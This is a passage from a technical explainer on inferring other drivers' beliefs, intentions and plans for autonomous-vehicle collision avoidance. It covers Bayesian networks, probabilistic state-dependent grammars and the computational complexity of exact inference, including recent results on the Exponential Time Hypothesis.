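The lack of a later signal is strong evidence against a pass only if the driver signalled the first move. Otherwise it means very little, and the observing vehicle should still leave room for the car to return.

### When the driver is wrong about the road

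The 1995 network assumes that drivers see everything around them. *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hamlet and Crane, 2015) drops this assumption. It models a car waiting at a stop sign where a side road meets a main road. The car's driver wants to turn left or right and may not have noticed the autonomous vehicle coming along the main road with right of way. A driver who wants to turn left will wait if they have seen the vehicle but may pull out in front of it if they haven't, so knowing the intended turn isn't enough to predict what they will do.

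Their dynamic Bayesian network repeats three relations at every time step:

```
what the driver sees:       Oₜ   = k(Sₜ, β, eₜ)
what the driver believes:   Bₜ₊₁ = g(Bₜ, Oₜ₊₁)
what the driver does:       uₜ   = h(xₜ, Bₜ, I)
```

S stands for the true positions and speeds of both vehicles. If there is a clear line of sight, the driver notices the autonomous vehicle with probability β at each step and sees its position with error e. The belief B is either a single assumed position for the autonomous vehicle or empty, meaning the driver thinks the road is clear. The driver's steering and acceleration u depend on the state of their own car x, the belief B and the intended turn I. The last line doesn't include the autonomous vehicle's true position, so a driver who hasn't noticed it behaves as if it weren't there.

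The autonomous vehicle infers the driver's belief B and intended turn I together, using a large set of guesses that each include both. The program moves every guess forward one step, compares the result with the measured positions, and keeps more copies of the guesses that fit. If the best explanation is a left turn by a driver who thinks the road is clear, the vehicle brakes hard.

Hamlet and Crane simulated 1,000 encounters. The autonomous vehicle travelled at about 48 km/h, and β was 0.05 per tenth of a second, which gives the other driver a 40 per cent chance of noticing the vehicle within the first second. The other car cut in front 417 times, and the vehicle avoided 98 per cent of the collisions that would have followed. In a separate run, a simpler controller that braked only when some part of the other car entered its lane avoided 47 per cent. At that speed, the vehicle needs about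 18 metres and 2.7 seconds to stop, so waiting until the lane is blocked is often too late.

A longer paper, *A 'Cognitive Driving Framework' for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a second situation, in which an oncoming car may turn left across the vehicle's path. It also adds a third controller, which assumes the other car will keep its current speed and direction. The vehicle now brakes when the estimated probability of a collision 1.6 seconds ahead reaches 0.35.

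| Situation | Method | Collisions avoided | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out from a stop sign | infer belief and intended turn | 94.6% | 9.4% |
| | assume constant speed and direction | 98.2% | 43.3% |
| | brake once the lane is blocked | 47.3% | 0% |
| Oncoming car turns left | infer belief and intended turn | 93.9% | 34.1% |
| | assume constant speed and direction | 8.6% | 8.0% |
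| | brake once the lane is blocked | 2.5% | 0% |

The belief model is the only method that works in both situations, but it raises many false alarms when the other car is already moving. Of 557 oncoming drivers who were going to turn left and give way, it classified 273 as about to cut in. It correctly inferred that they would turn, but not that they had seen the autonomous vehicle, presumably because drivers who have seen it approach the junction in much the same way as drivers who haven't, until they start to brake.

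Some of the success comes from the design of the test. The simulated drivers followed the same decision rules that the program used to interpret them, which real drivers would not do. Cut-ins were also far more common than on a real road, at about 40 per cent of encounters in the first situation and 20 per cent in the second. Hamlet and Crane also didn't test a version that infers the intended turn but not the belief, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from modelling false beliefs.

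Later work describes drivers' mistakes in more detail. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) distinguishes between failing to notice a car, misjudging its speed and expecting it to take the wrong path. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) models a distracted driver as assuming that the car ahead is still going at the speed it had when they last looked. Both models are meant to help the driver of the car they are installed in, where a camera can record where the driver is looking. An autonomous vehicle can rarely see where another car's driver is looking, so it has to infer the mistake from that car's motion.

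### A grammar that depends on the road

The 1995 network covers two steps, but a car may stay in view for many minutes. Adding variables for each new observation would eventually make the network too large to use. The PSDG instead describes driving with a small set of rules applied repeatedly.

A grammar of this kind works by replacing each item with its parts. In a grammar for English, "sentence" might become "noun phrase, verb phrase", and each phrase is then broken down until only words are left. In a driving grammar, a plan is broken down into subplans until only elementary actions are left. A PSDG makes the probability of each replacement rule, or *production*, depend on the state of the road and the driver, whereas an ordinary probabilistic grammar keeps it fixed. Driving requires this dependence because, for example, the probability of a pass to the left should fall to almost nothing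 when a lorry is on that side.

Formally, Pynadath and Wellman define a PSDG as a list of seven items, ⟨Σ, N, S, Q, P, π₀, π₁⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the driving grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | terminal symbols, which the grammar cannot expand further | elementary actions, such as Left |
| N | nonterminal symbols | plans, such as Pass |
| S | the start symbol, one of N | Drive |
| Q | the possible states | positions and speeds of the cars, plus the driver's preferences |
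| P | productions of the form X → ξ (p) | Drive → Pass Drive (p₃) |
| π₀ | probabilities of the initial states | where the cars are and what the driver may want |
| π₁ | transition function | how an action changes the state |

In a production, X is a plan and ξ is the sequence that replaces it. The function p takes a state q and returns the probability of this expansion. In every state, the probabilities of each plan's possible expansions must add up to one. When a plan begins at step t, the driver chooses its expansion using the previous state, Qᵗ⁻¹.

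The transition function π₁(qₜ₋₁, x, qₜ) gives the probability that the state becomes qₜ if it was qₜ₋₁ and the driver took action x. It covers the effect of the action and the movement of the other cars. The next state depends only on the previous state and the action, so the driver's plan affects the next state only through the action.

Pynadath and Wellman illustrate the language with a simplified grammar of seven productions:

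```
Drive → Stay Drive     (p₀)
Drive → Left Drive     (p₁, zero if the car is already in the left lane)
Drive → Right Drive    (p₂)
Drive → Pass Drive     (p₃)
Drive → Exit           (p₄)
Pass  → Left Right     (p₅)
Pass  → Right Left     (p₆)
```

Four of the five expansions of Drive end in Drive again, so the driver keeps choosing manoeuvres until Exit ends the sequence. To leave, a driver in the middle lane chooses Right and later Exit. The intended exit, which is part of the state, connects these two choices, and the model has no separate plan for "heading towards an exit".

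The next table gives invented probabilities for a car in the middle lane behind a slower one. The probability of exiting is always zero because the car has to reach the right lane first. The last column is p₆, the share of passes that go to the right.

| State | Stay | Left | Right | Pass | Passes on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane free, intended exit far away | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
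| Left lane occupied, intended exit far away | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Left lane free, intended exit close | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Now the car moves right. In the first state, a pass on the right (0.50 × 0.10) and a plain lane change (0.05) are equally likely. The probability of a pass is 68 per cent in the second state and about 1 per cent in the third. The first and third states look the same from outside, because they differ only in the driver's intended exit.

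The observing vehicle therefore has to infer the driver's preference and plan together. If it starts with a 30 per cent probability that the driver wants the next exit, and can see that the left lane is free, the driver's move to the right raises that probability to 72 per cent. The probability that the driver is passing is then 15 per cent.

### Expanding Drive into a pass

In the worked example by Pynadath and Wellman, a car comes up behind slower traffic, overtakes on the left and moves back. The grammar generates this as follows:

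```
step 1   Drive → Pass Drive    the driver chooses with probability p₃(Q⁰)
         Pass → Left Right     the driver chooses with probability p₅(Q⁰)
         Left                  the car moves; π₁(Q⁰, Left, Q¹) gives the new state
step 2   Drive, Pass           both continue, with no new choice
         Right                 the car moves; π₁(Q¹, Right, Q²) gives the new state
step 3   Drive                 the pass is over; the driver chooses again, using Q²
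```

At the first step, the driver makes a general choice and a specific one, then acts. In the new state, Q¹, the car is in the left lane, ahead of the other two. At the second step, Left is complete but Pass isn't, so the next action is Right. The grammar records this progress with a pair of numbers at each level. The pair for Pass changes from ⟨5,1⟩ to ⟨5,2⟩, which means "production 5, second item". When Right is complete, so is Pass, and the driver expands the remaining Drive based on the state of the road at that point.

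The probability of this whole history, starting from Q⁰, is the product of the choices and the state changes:

```
p₃(Q⁰) × p₅(Q⁰) × π₁(Q⁰, Left, Q¹) × π₁(Q¹, Right, Q²)
```

With the invented figures for a free left lane, the two choices that lead to a pass have a combined probability of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and a plain change to the left has a probability of 0.20. If the observing vehicle has seen only the first move, the probability of a pass is therefore 0.45 out of 0.65, or 69 per cent. The chain of open plans (Drive, Pass, Left) is the plan hierarchy at that moment, and an observing vehicle can try to infer any level of it, including the next action.

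### Waiting, moving and giving up

The simplified grammar treats a lane change as a single action. The full grammar breaks it into two subplans, StartLeft and ExecuteLeft, because a driver who has decided to change lanes often has to wait for a gap.

```
StartLeft   → Stay StartLeft    wait another step
StartLeft   → MoveLeft          begin to move across
StartLeft   → Stay              give up before moving
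ExecuteLeft → Stay              give up after StartLeft
```

MoveLeft shifts the car about one metre to the left. While the gap is unsafe, the first production has a high probability and the car stays in its lane. When the gap becomes safe, the second production becomes the more probable one. ExecuteLeft then produces further MoveLeft actions until the car is fully in the new lane. The probabilities depend on the driver as well as the road, so an aggressive driver can accept a gap that a cautious one would reject.

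If the driver no longer has a reason to change lane, for example because the slow car ahead has moved away, the two "give up" productions become the most likely. The lane change then ends within two steps, and the driver can choose another manoeuvre.

A driver waiting to change lane and a driver with no wish to do so both take the same visible action, Stay. The observing vehicle can tell them apart only through the state. A car that stays close behind a slow lorry while fast traffic fills the left lane is probably waiting, particularly if its driver has shown a preference for higher speeds. A filter that uses only sideways motion has no evidence of this until the car starts to change lane.

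The grammar also retains more information when a driver abandons a plan. In the previous section, a filter that returned to "keep" kept no record of the abandoned attempt. With the grammar, the plan still ends, but the driver's preferred speed and aggressiveness are part of the state and carry over. An attempt to pass raises the estimated probability that the driver wants to go faster, which makes a second attempt more likely.

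Mistakes are harder to represent. The grammar gives a driver who has reached the intended exit a small probability of starting to pass, to represent the chance that the driver didn't notice the exit. Pynadath and Wellman prefer this to a separate variable for the driver's belief because every hidden variable increases the computation needed for inference. But the chance of a mistake at each choice is then independent of any earlier mistake. In Hamlet and Crane's model, a driver who hasn't noticed a vehicle remains unaware of it until they look, which is closer to how people miss things.

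### The full model and the work of writing it

The full traffic grammar has 14 plans, 7 actions and 40 productions, each of which replaces a plan with two symbols on average. Where it reports running times, the paper gives the number of productions as 37. The state has 15 features with an average of 431 possible values each. Three of them describe the driver's mental state: preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. Pynadath and Wellman treat the other twelve, including lane, speed and the positions of nearby cars, as fully visible.

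People had to write these models by hand. For the 1995 network, that meant choosing the variables and the links between them, then filling in a probability table for each variable. The table for lane manoeuvres alone needs an entry for every combination of the factors that affect them. Pynadath and Wellman reused part of the driver's decision process from the BATmobile, Berkeley's simulated automated taxi. For the grammar, they wrote the plans, the productions, the state features and the transition function from scratch, along with a function for each production that gives its probability in any state. They compare these functions to a decision tree that tests the driver's preferred speed, the car ahead and the distance to the exit to arrive at a probability.

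Neither paper tests how accurately its model recognises the plans of recorded drivers. The 1995 paper works through the three-lane scene, and the 2000 paper reports how fast inference runs. Other parts of the 1995 project did use real highway video, but for finding and tracking vehicles. The two models show that context and preferences can enter plan recognition in a consistent way, but not that their plans and probabilities match what drivers do.

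Pynadath and Wellman suggest learning the grammar from examples of driving labelled with the correct plans. Such labels would be hard to get, since even a person watching a video has to guess what the driver intended. Oza, in *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior*, tried to learn a network's probabilities without labels, using drivers in the Berkeley simulator. He specified the network's variables and links by hand and used an algorithm to find the probabilities that best explained the simulated cars' movements. One version of the network had only visible variables. Another added two hidden ones, "WantsChange" and "LaneChange", and a third also estimated whether the car had reached its desired speed.

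Oza measured how much probability each network gave to sequences of 30 movements, where each movement was one of 21 combinations of sideways speed and acceleration. The network with only visible variables gave the correct combination an average probability (geometric mean) of 26 per cent per step. This was slightly worse than the 29 per cent he got by assuming that each car would repeat its last movement. Adding the hidden variables raised the network's average to 34 per cent, and adding desired speed raised it to 39 per cent. A program with access to the simulated drivers' decision rules reached 74 per cent.

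The hidden variables also took on sensible meanings. In the trained network, the probability of wanting to change lane fell as the gap to the car ahead grew, with the largest drops for gaps beyond 25 metres. The simulated drivers kept an average gap of 25 metres and ignored cars more than 40 metres ahead. However, Oza had chosen starting probabilities that already favoured these meanings, and he left real vehicles to future work.

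### Translating the model into an ordinary grammar

If the number of states is finite, an ordinary probabilistic grammar can generate the same behaviour as a PSDG, with the same probabilities. Each plan X becomes a family of symbols ⟨qᵢ, X, q_f⟩, meaning "plan X, beginning in state qᵢ and ending in state q_f". The new grammar can give each production a fixed probability because the symbol's name includes the state that the probability depends on.

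To see what this does to the size of the grammar, suppose the state is only the car's lane, with three possible values. One version of the rule for passing on the left is:

```
⟨middle, Pass, middle⟩ → ⟨middle, Left, left⟩ ⟨left, Right, middle⟩
```

The rule refers to the lane at three moments: before Left, between Left and Right, and after Right. The car could be in any of three lanes at each moment, so the production Pass → Left Right turns into as many as 3³ = 27 productions, although most of them have a probability of zero. A production with m symbols on its right-hand side has m + 1 such moments. With |Q| states, the translated grammar can be up to |Q|^(m+1) times as large as the original, where m is now the length of the longest right-hand side.

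In the full traffic model, |Q| is about 6 × 10¹⁴ and the longest production has three symbols, so the factor is (6 × 10¹⁴)⁴, or about 10⁵⁹. No computer could store a grammar that large, so standard parsing programs can't be applied to the model this way. Most of these programs also require a complete sequence of actions, but an observing vehicle has to infer the plan while the driver is still carrying it out.

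## Why exact inference over plan hierarchies becomes intractable

A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the 10⁵⁹-fold growth of the translated grammar because it describes only the present moment, not every way a plan could begin and end. Pynadath and Wellman developed a method to convert a PSDG into such a network automatically, but the resulting networks were impractical because their belief state must include a probability for every combination of road, driver and open plans, which is far too many to store.

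### Counting the entries

At each level of the plan hierarchy, the network stores a pair such as ⟨5,2⟩, for the production in progress and its active symbol. The size of the full table is roughly the number of states multiplied by the number of such pairs at every level:

```
entries ≈ |Q| × |P|^d × m^d

|Q|   states of the road and the driver        6 × 10¹⁴
|P|   productions in the grammar               37
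m     symbols in the longest production        3
d     levels in the plan hierarchy             6

entries ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ × 37⁶ × 3⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷
```

Pynadath and Wellman give the figure as "more than 10²⁵". The formula gives a larger number partly because it assumes every production has three symbols. With two, the average, it gives about 10²⁶. A supercomputer reading 10¹⁸ entries a second would need about 35 years to read the larger table once.

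| Addition to the model | Effect on the full table |
|---|---|
| One more level in the plan hierarchy | 37 × 3 = 111 times as many entries |
| A hidden feature with v values, such as aggressiveness | v times as many |
| A visible feature with v values, such as lane | v times as many, until a measurement fixes its value |

The number of productions can also grow quickly. A PSDG has to list the steps of a plan in order, so if a driver can carry out five steps in any order, the grammar needs 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 productions for that one plan.

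However, the vehicle can easily discard much of the table. Once it has measured the visible features, only 18 states remain possible, one for each combination of the three mental-state features. That leaves 18 × 111⁶ entries, or about 3 × 10¹³.

Most of these combinations can't happen, such as a driver who is exiting at one level and halfway through a pass at the next. In the simplified grammar with seven productions, two levels with up to 14 pairs each give 196 combinations, but the grammar allows only eight. In the full grammar, each plan has five or six possible next symbols on average, so six levels give roughly tens of thousands of legal chains, compared with 1.9 × 10¹² in the formula. A program that stored only legal chains could probably hold an exact belief about one driver on an ordinary computer. The number of chains still grows exponentially with depth, but by a factor of about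 six per level instead of 111.

Hidden features are harder to remove. If the modeller adds one for attention, with the values "alert", "distracted" and "not looking", the 18 possible states become 54. The predict step has to consider every pair of an earlier state and a later one, so the work can grow ninefold. Pynadath and Wellman call the number of hidden states the limiting factor for their own, much more efficient algorithm.

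### How two drivers' hidden states become linked

Most variables in a traffic model directly influence only a few others. A driver reacts to the car in front, for example, but not to where that car's driver plans to leave the highway. The belief state doesn't stay as sparse as the model, because variables that never influence each other directly can become correlated through events they both influenced. It therefore can't always be split into small independent tables, one for each driver, which would make inference easier.

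Suppose car A is directly ahead of car B in the middle lane, and a lorry hides A from the observing vehicle.

- At the start, there is a 30 per cent chance that A's driver wants the next exit and a 30 per cent chance that B's driver is aggressive. The two are independent.
- In the first step, A may ease off. The probability is 0.8 if its driver wants the exit and 0.1 otherwise. The observing vehicle can't see whether this happens.
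- In the second step, B pulls out to the left, in full view. If A eased off, an aggressive driver does this with probability 0.9 and a calm one with probability 0.5. If A didn't, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05.

Adding up the possibilities for what A did in the first step gives this belief state:

| | B's driver is aggressive | B's driver is calm |
|---|---|---|
| A's driver wants the exit | 25% | 31% |
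| A's driver does not | 27% | 17% |

The probability that A's driver wants the exit is now 56 per cent, and the probability that B's driver is aggressive is 52 per cent. If the two were still independent, the top left entry would be 0.56 × 0.52, or 29 per cent. The actual entry is lower because either explanation is enough to explain B's move, so if one is true, the other becomes less likely.

In the third step, B cuts in sharply in front of another car, which establishes that its driver is aggressive. The probability that A's driver wants the exit should fall from 56 to 48 per cent, even though the observing vehicle has observed nothing new about A. A vehicle that kept a separate table for each driver would leave it at 56 per cent.

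If a third car behind B reacts to B's move, its driver's hidden state becomes linked to those of the other two drivers. In a line of ten cars, where each driver reacts to the car in front, all the hidden variables can be correlated after about ten steps. Approximate methods such as projection take advantage of the fact that many of these correlations are weak, but an exact belief state has to store them all.

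### Growth with the number of cars

If each of n drivers has k possible manoeuvres, the joint belief state has kⁿ entries. In the next table, k is 5, for the five choices in the simplified grammar (stay, left, right, pass and exit). In the third column, each driver also has one of the 18 mental states, which makes 90 combinations per driver.

| Cars | Manoeuvres only | Manoeuvres and mental states | Same, with a separate table for each car |
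|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 8,100 | 180 |
| 4 | 625 | 66 million | 360 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 720 |

The 1995 model has room for eight cars around the observing vehicle. At eight bytes per entry, a joint table of their manoeuvres takes about 3 megabytes, and one that also includes their mental states takes 34 petabytes. Wellman and Russell's project avoided this growth by keeping a separate network for each vehicle, but this rules out corrections like the one from 56 to 48 per cent.

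### What is hard about inference in general

These counts show that exact inference using the table takes too much computation, but they don't rule out a more efficient algorithm that gets the same answers without it. Computer scientists have shown that such an algorithm would also solve other problems that seem very hard.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate the connection with a small puzzle. Four variables can each take the value a, b or c, and each of four constraints lists the pairs of values that two of the variables may take together. To turn the puzzle into a Bayesian network, they make each variable's three values equally likely and add a true-or-false node for each constraint. Further nodes combine these into a final node that is true only if all the constraints hold.

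Three of the 81 possible combinations of values satisfy every constraint, so the final node is true with probability 3/81. An algorithm can tell whether this probability is above zero only by deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and it has to count the solutions to find the exact value.

Deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which almost nobody expects, no algorithm can perform inference on every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

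Later results put the problem in classes that are probably even harder. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold such as one half is PP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether most candidate solutions to a puzzle are correct. Computing the probability exactly is as hard as counting the correct solutions, and counting problems of this kind form a class called #P.

Approximate inference is also hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given some evidence to within any fixed error smaller than one half. An error of one half is trivial to guarantee, because an algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than that.

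Inference is difficult because it must account for the observed evidence. Without evidence, a program can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often an event occurs, which usually estimates its probability to within one percentage point. But if the observed movements had only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, probably none of the 10,000 runs would match them, so the program would have nothing to count. Methods that steer the simulation towards the evidence often work well, but none can guarantee accuracy on every network in a reasonable amount of computing time.

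### Treewidth and the cost of standard methods

Exact inference is fast in some networks. A hidden Markov model, for example, is a chain, and inference takes little time even when the chain is long. Treewidth measures how far a network is from this simple case.

Finding a network's treewidth starts with removing the arrows and linking any two variables that influence the same third one. Links are then added until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it, and they are chosen to keep the largest group of mutually linked variables as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A chain has a treewidth of 1, a simple loop has 2, and a square grid with g variables on each side has g.

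The standard exact method, junction-tree propagation, keeps a table for each of these groups. With N variables that have q values each and a treewidth of w, the cost is roughly

```
N × q^(w+1)
```

The computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the length of the network but exponentially with its treewidth, which reflects how many variables the algorithm must consider together. If each variable has five possible values, a table covering two variables needs 25 entries, one covering nine needs about 2 million, and one covering 21 needs about 5 × 10¹⁴.

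Traffic models easily produce high treewidth. For example, suppose a model covers a line of eight cars over ten time steps, and each driver's hidden state depends on that driver's own previous state and on that of the driver in front. The links form a grid eight variables wide, so the treewidth is at least eight. With 90 values per driver, a single group needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ entries. The table of cars shows the same growth.

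### The treewidth lower bound after October 2026

Kwisthout and colleagues concluded that no other algorithm could handle high treewidth efficiently if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Under ETH, solving 3-SAT for a formula with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero.

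Their proof builds on a 2007 result by Dániel Marx about constraint puzzles. Because their translation of a puzzle into a Bayesian network raises the treewidth by at most three, Marx's lower bound carries over almost unchanged. It says that if ETH holds, no algorithm can solve all inference problems in time

```
f(G) × ‖B‖^o(w / log w)
```

where ‖B‖ is the size of the network in bits, w is its treewidth and f is any computable function of its graph G. The o( ) stands for anything that grows more slowly than w / log w. In other words, the exponent has to grow almost in proportion to treewidth.

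ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the formula's size. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, which one of the company's internal models found independently. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

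Kwisthout and colleagues proved that if a fast enough inference algorithm exists, ETH is false. Their theorem is still correct, but since ETH is false anyway, it no longer counts against such an algorithm, though one may still not exist. Lance Fortnow makes the general point in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that results researchers derived from ETH may still be true but need a different proof.

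The counting version of the hypothesis, #ETH, is also false and so cannot replace the original, because both new algorithms count the solutions of a formula as well as deciding whether one exists. This affects exact inference directly, since exact inference is a form of counting. If a network's variables have two values and few parents each, and its probabilities have a fixed number of digits, the network can be represented as a counting problem only a constant factor larger. The new algorithms can therefore, at least in principle, do exact inference in such networks in slightly less than exponential time.

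In practice they change nothing for a vehicle. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Several weaker assumptions survive, and some of them support similar lower bounds.

| Assumption | What it says no algorithm can do | Status in December 2026 |
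|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | solve 3-SAT in time n^c, for any fixed c | open |
| NP ⊄ P/poly | the same, even with a different program for each input size | open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0 | open |
| #SH | count the solutions of 3-SAT that fast | open |
| ETH | solve 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) with c as close to zero as desired | false |
| #ETH | count the solutions of 3-SAT that fast | false |

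*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to SH, which dates from 1990. It shows that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Bounds for Bayesian inference aren't among them, but the paper's method covers that case. The usual translation turns a formula into a network with only a few two-valued variables for each of the formula's variables and clauses. Therefore, if SH holds, no algorithm can do exact inference on every network in time 2^(w^(1−ε)), even with an extra factor polynomial in the network's size. This is only slightly weaker than the bound ETH would have given for such networks.

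Another replacement concerns the problem of finding a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all linked to one another. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes that no algorithm can find one in time F(k) × N^c, where N is the number of vertices, F is any computable function and c is the same for every k. From this assumption, Molter recovers many of the old treewidth bounds for graph problems.

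Molter's assumption also applies to inference. Searching for a clique of size k is a constraint puzzle with k variables, and Kwisthout and colleagues' construction turns it into a network with a treewidth of at most k + 2. An inference algorithm that took time f(w) × ‖B‖^c would therefore find cliques faster than the assumption allows. If the assumption holds, the power of ‖B‖ has to keep rising as treewidth increases. However, this argument, like Marx's, uses variables whose number of values grows with the problem, and a driver's manoeuvre has only a handful of values.

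### A bound that doesn't need the refuted hypothesis

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) avoids that limitation by considering only two-valued variables. It also shows that no special family of high-treewidth graphs is easy, a possibility left open by ordinary hardness results, which show only that some networks are difficult. For any sequence of graphs with increasing treewidth, the time needed for exact inference under the worst choice of probabilities grows faster than any fixed power of the treewidth.

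The proof uses large grids. One graph fits inside another if deleting variables and links, and merging linked variables, turns the larger graph into the smaller one. Any planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing links, fits inside a large enough grid, and a grid fits inside any graph with high enough treewidth. Suitable probabilities can do the same deleting and merging, because a link that treats all combinations equally has no effect, and a link that forces two variables to be equal merges them. An algorithm for the larger graph could therefore solve any planar inference problem, and planar inference is already NP-hard.

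The main result originally depended on two assumptions. The first, NP ⊄ P/poly, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The October algorithms don't contradict it, because they are still far slower than polynomial time. The second was that the treewidth needed to guarantee a g × g grid grows only polynomially in g. In 2008, the best proven bound was exponential in g⁵. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved the second assumption, so only the first remains.

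Chandrasekaran and colleagues also derived sharper bounds from ETH, such as a running time of at least 2^(c√w), with c > 0, for planar graphs, but these bounds are no longer supported. A version of SH that allowed a different program for each input size would restore nearly the same bound for planar graphs, with an exponent of w^(1/2−ε) instead of c√w.

None of the open assumptions is certain. Bill Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists three widely believed hardness conjectures that AI systems had recently refuted, including ETH. Brunner and colleagues suggest weaker hypotheses to use if SH also fails. The claim that exact inference has no generally fast algorithm is safer than any particular formula for how much computation it needs.

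### From worst cases to ordinary traffic

A worst-case theorem shows that every algorithm is slow on some networks, but those may not include a model of a highway with six cars. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, often with constraints that must hold exactly, while the probabilities in a driving model are usually less extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether inference stays hard when the probabilities can vary only within limits.

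Treewidth also leaves out regularities that the graph doesn't show. In the simplified grammar, the second half of a pass always follows the first, but the graph shows only that one variable depends on the other. Storing only legal chains exploits this regularity, and the PSDG algorithm exploits it further. Kwisthout and colleagues likewise accept that some classes of network may have properties that a specialised algorithm can use.

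Good sensors help even more, because measuring one variable can make two others independent. In the two-car example, suppose the lorry moves away and the observing vehicle sees A slow down before B pulls out. The probability that A's driver wants the exit is then 77 per cent, and the probability that B's driver is aggressive is 44 per cent. These two possibilities are independent again, because the observing vehicle has now seen the slowing that B reacted to. If the vehicle's beliefs about the drivers start out independent, and drivers respond only to movements it can also measure, it can keep a separate belief about each driver without losing accuracy.

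Exact inference is possible in much ordinary traffic if the model is simple. Four nearby cars with three possible manoeuvres each give 81 combinations, and a vehicle can update the probabilities of all of them many times a second. The amount of computation becomes a problem when the model must also cover the mental states and long-term plans of many drivers whose movements are partly hidden. Dense merging traffic comes closest to this, because lorries block the view and drivers react to what they expect their neighbours to do as well as to what their neighbours have done. Because of these expectations, even perfect measurements of position and speed would leave the drivers' hidden plans dependent on one another.

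## A smaller belief state that stays exact

The full table for one driver is large because it has an entry for every combination of plans at all six levels of the hierarchy. Pynadath and Wellman instead keep separate tables for each level, which cuts the belief state for their traffic grammar from about 10²⁷ entries to about 12,000. They present this method as exact, and for some grammars it is. For others, a theorem about a closely related model shows that the separate tables omit information the vehicle needs.

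### Only finished plans change

Most of the plan hierarchy stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose a driver is passing on the left, so that Drive, Pass and Left are all open. What happens at any level depends on whether the subplan below it has finished:

- If the subplan is unfinished, nothing changes at this level. Pass stays at its first item for as long as the car is crossing into the left lane.
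- If the subplan has finished and another item follows, the plan moves on to that item. After Left, this pass always continues with Right.
- If the subplan was the last item, this level needs a new production. The driver chooses it using only the current state and the plan that the level above now calls for.

The first two outcomes involve no choice, and in the third the old productions have no further influence. Pynadath and Wellman conclude that the observing vehicle can store its beliefs about each level separately, as long as it does so for each possible state, including the driver's hidden preferences. A driver who wants the next exit makes different choices at every level from one who doesn't, so averaging over the two would make beliefs about the levels depend on each other again.

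### The tables

The simplified grammar with seven productions can illustrate what the tables contain. Suppose the observed car is in the middle lane behind a slower one, with the left lane free. The only hidden feature is whether the driver's intended exit is close, so there are two possible states. The probability that the exit is close is 30 per cent. The choice probabilities are the invented ones given earlier with the grammar, where nine passes in ten go to the left.

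| Table | Example of an entry | Exit far away | Exit close |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | probability of this state | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Plan symbol | the plan at the second level is Pass | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Production | the driver is at ⟨5,1⟩, the first half of a pass on the left | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Action | the next action is Left | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Termination | the second-level plan ends with this step | 0.50 | 0.92 |
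| Termination, given the plan | the same, if that plan is Pass | 0 | 0 |

Every row after the first is conditional on the state at the top of its column. The action entry of 0.65 combines plain changes to the left (0.20) with the first half of a pass on the left (0.45). A pass takes two steps and the other manoeuvres take one, so the termination entries are the probabilities that the driver isn't passing.

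### One observation of the passing car

The car now moves into the left lane. The algorithm first explains this move, working upwards from the actions. At each level it computes how probable the move was if the driver was carrying out that plan:

```
             exit far away                        exit close
Left         1                                    1
Pass         0.90 × 1 = 0.90                      0.90 × 1 = 0.90
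Drive        0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.65        0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.092
```

Each line reuses the results of the line above. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities. The probability that the exit is far away is 0.70 × 0.65 / (0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.092), or 94 per cent. The probability that the driver is passing is 69 per cent if the exit is far away and 78 per cent if it is close. Averaged over the two states, the probability of passing has risen from 37 to 70 per cent.

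The second phase predicts the next action. If the driver was making a plain lane change, that plan is over and the driver chooses again, now from the left lane. Suppose the driver then moves right with probability 0.15 if their exit is far away and 0.70 if it is close, and otherwise stays in the lane. If the driver is passing, the next action is certainly Right.

```
P(Right next | exit far away) = 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.15 = 0.74
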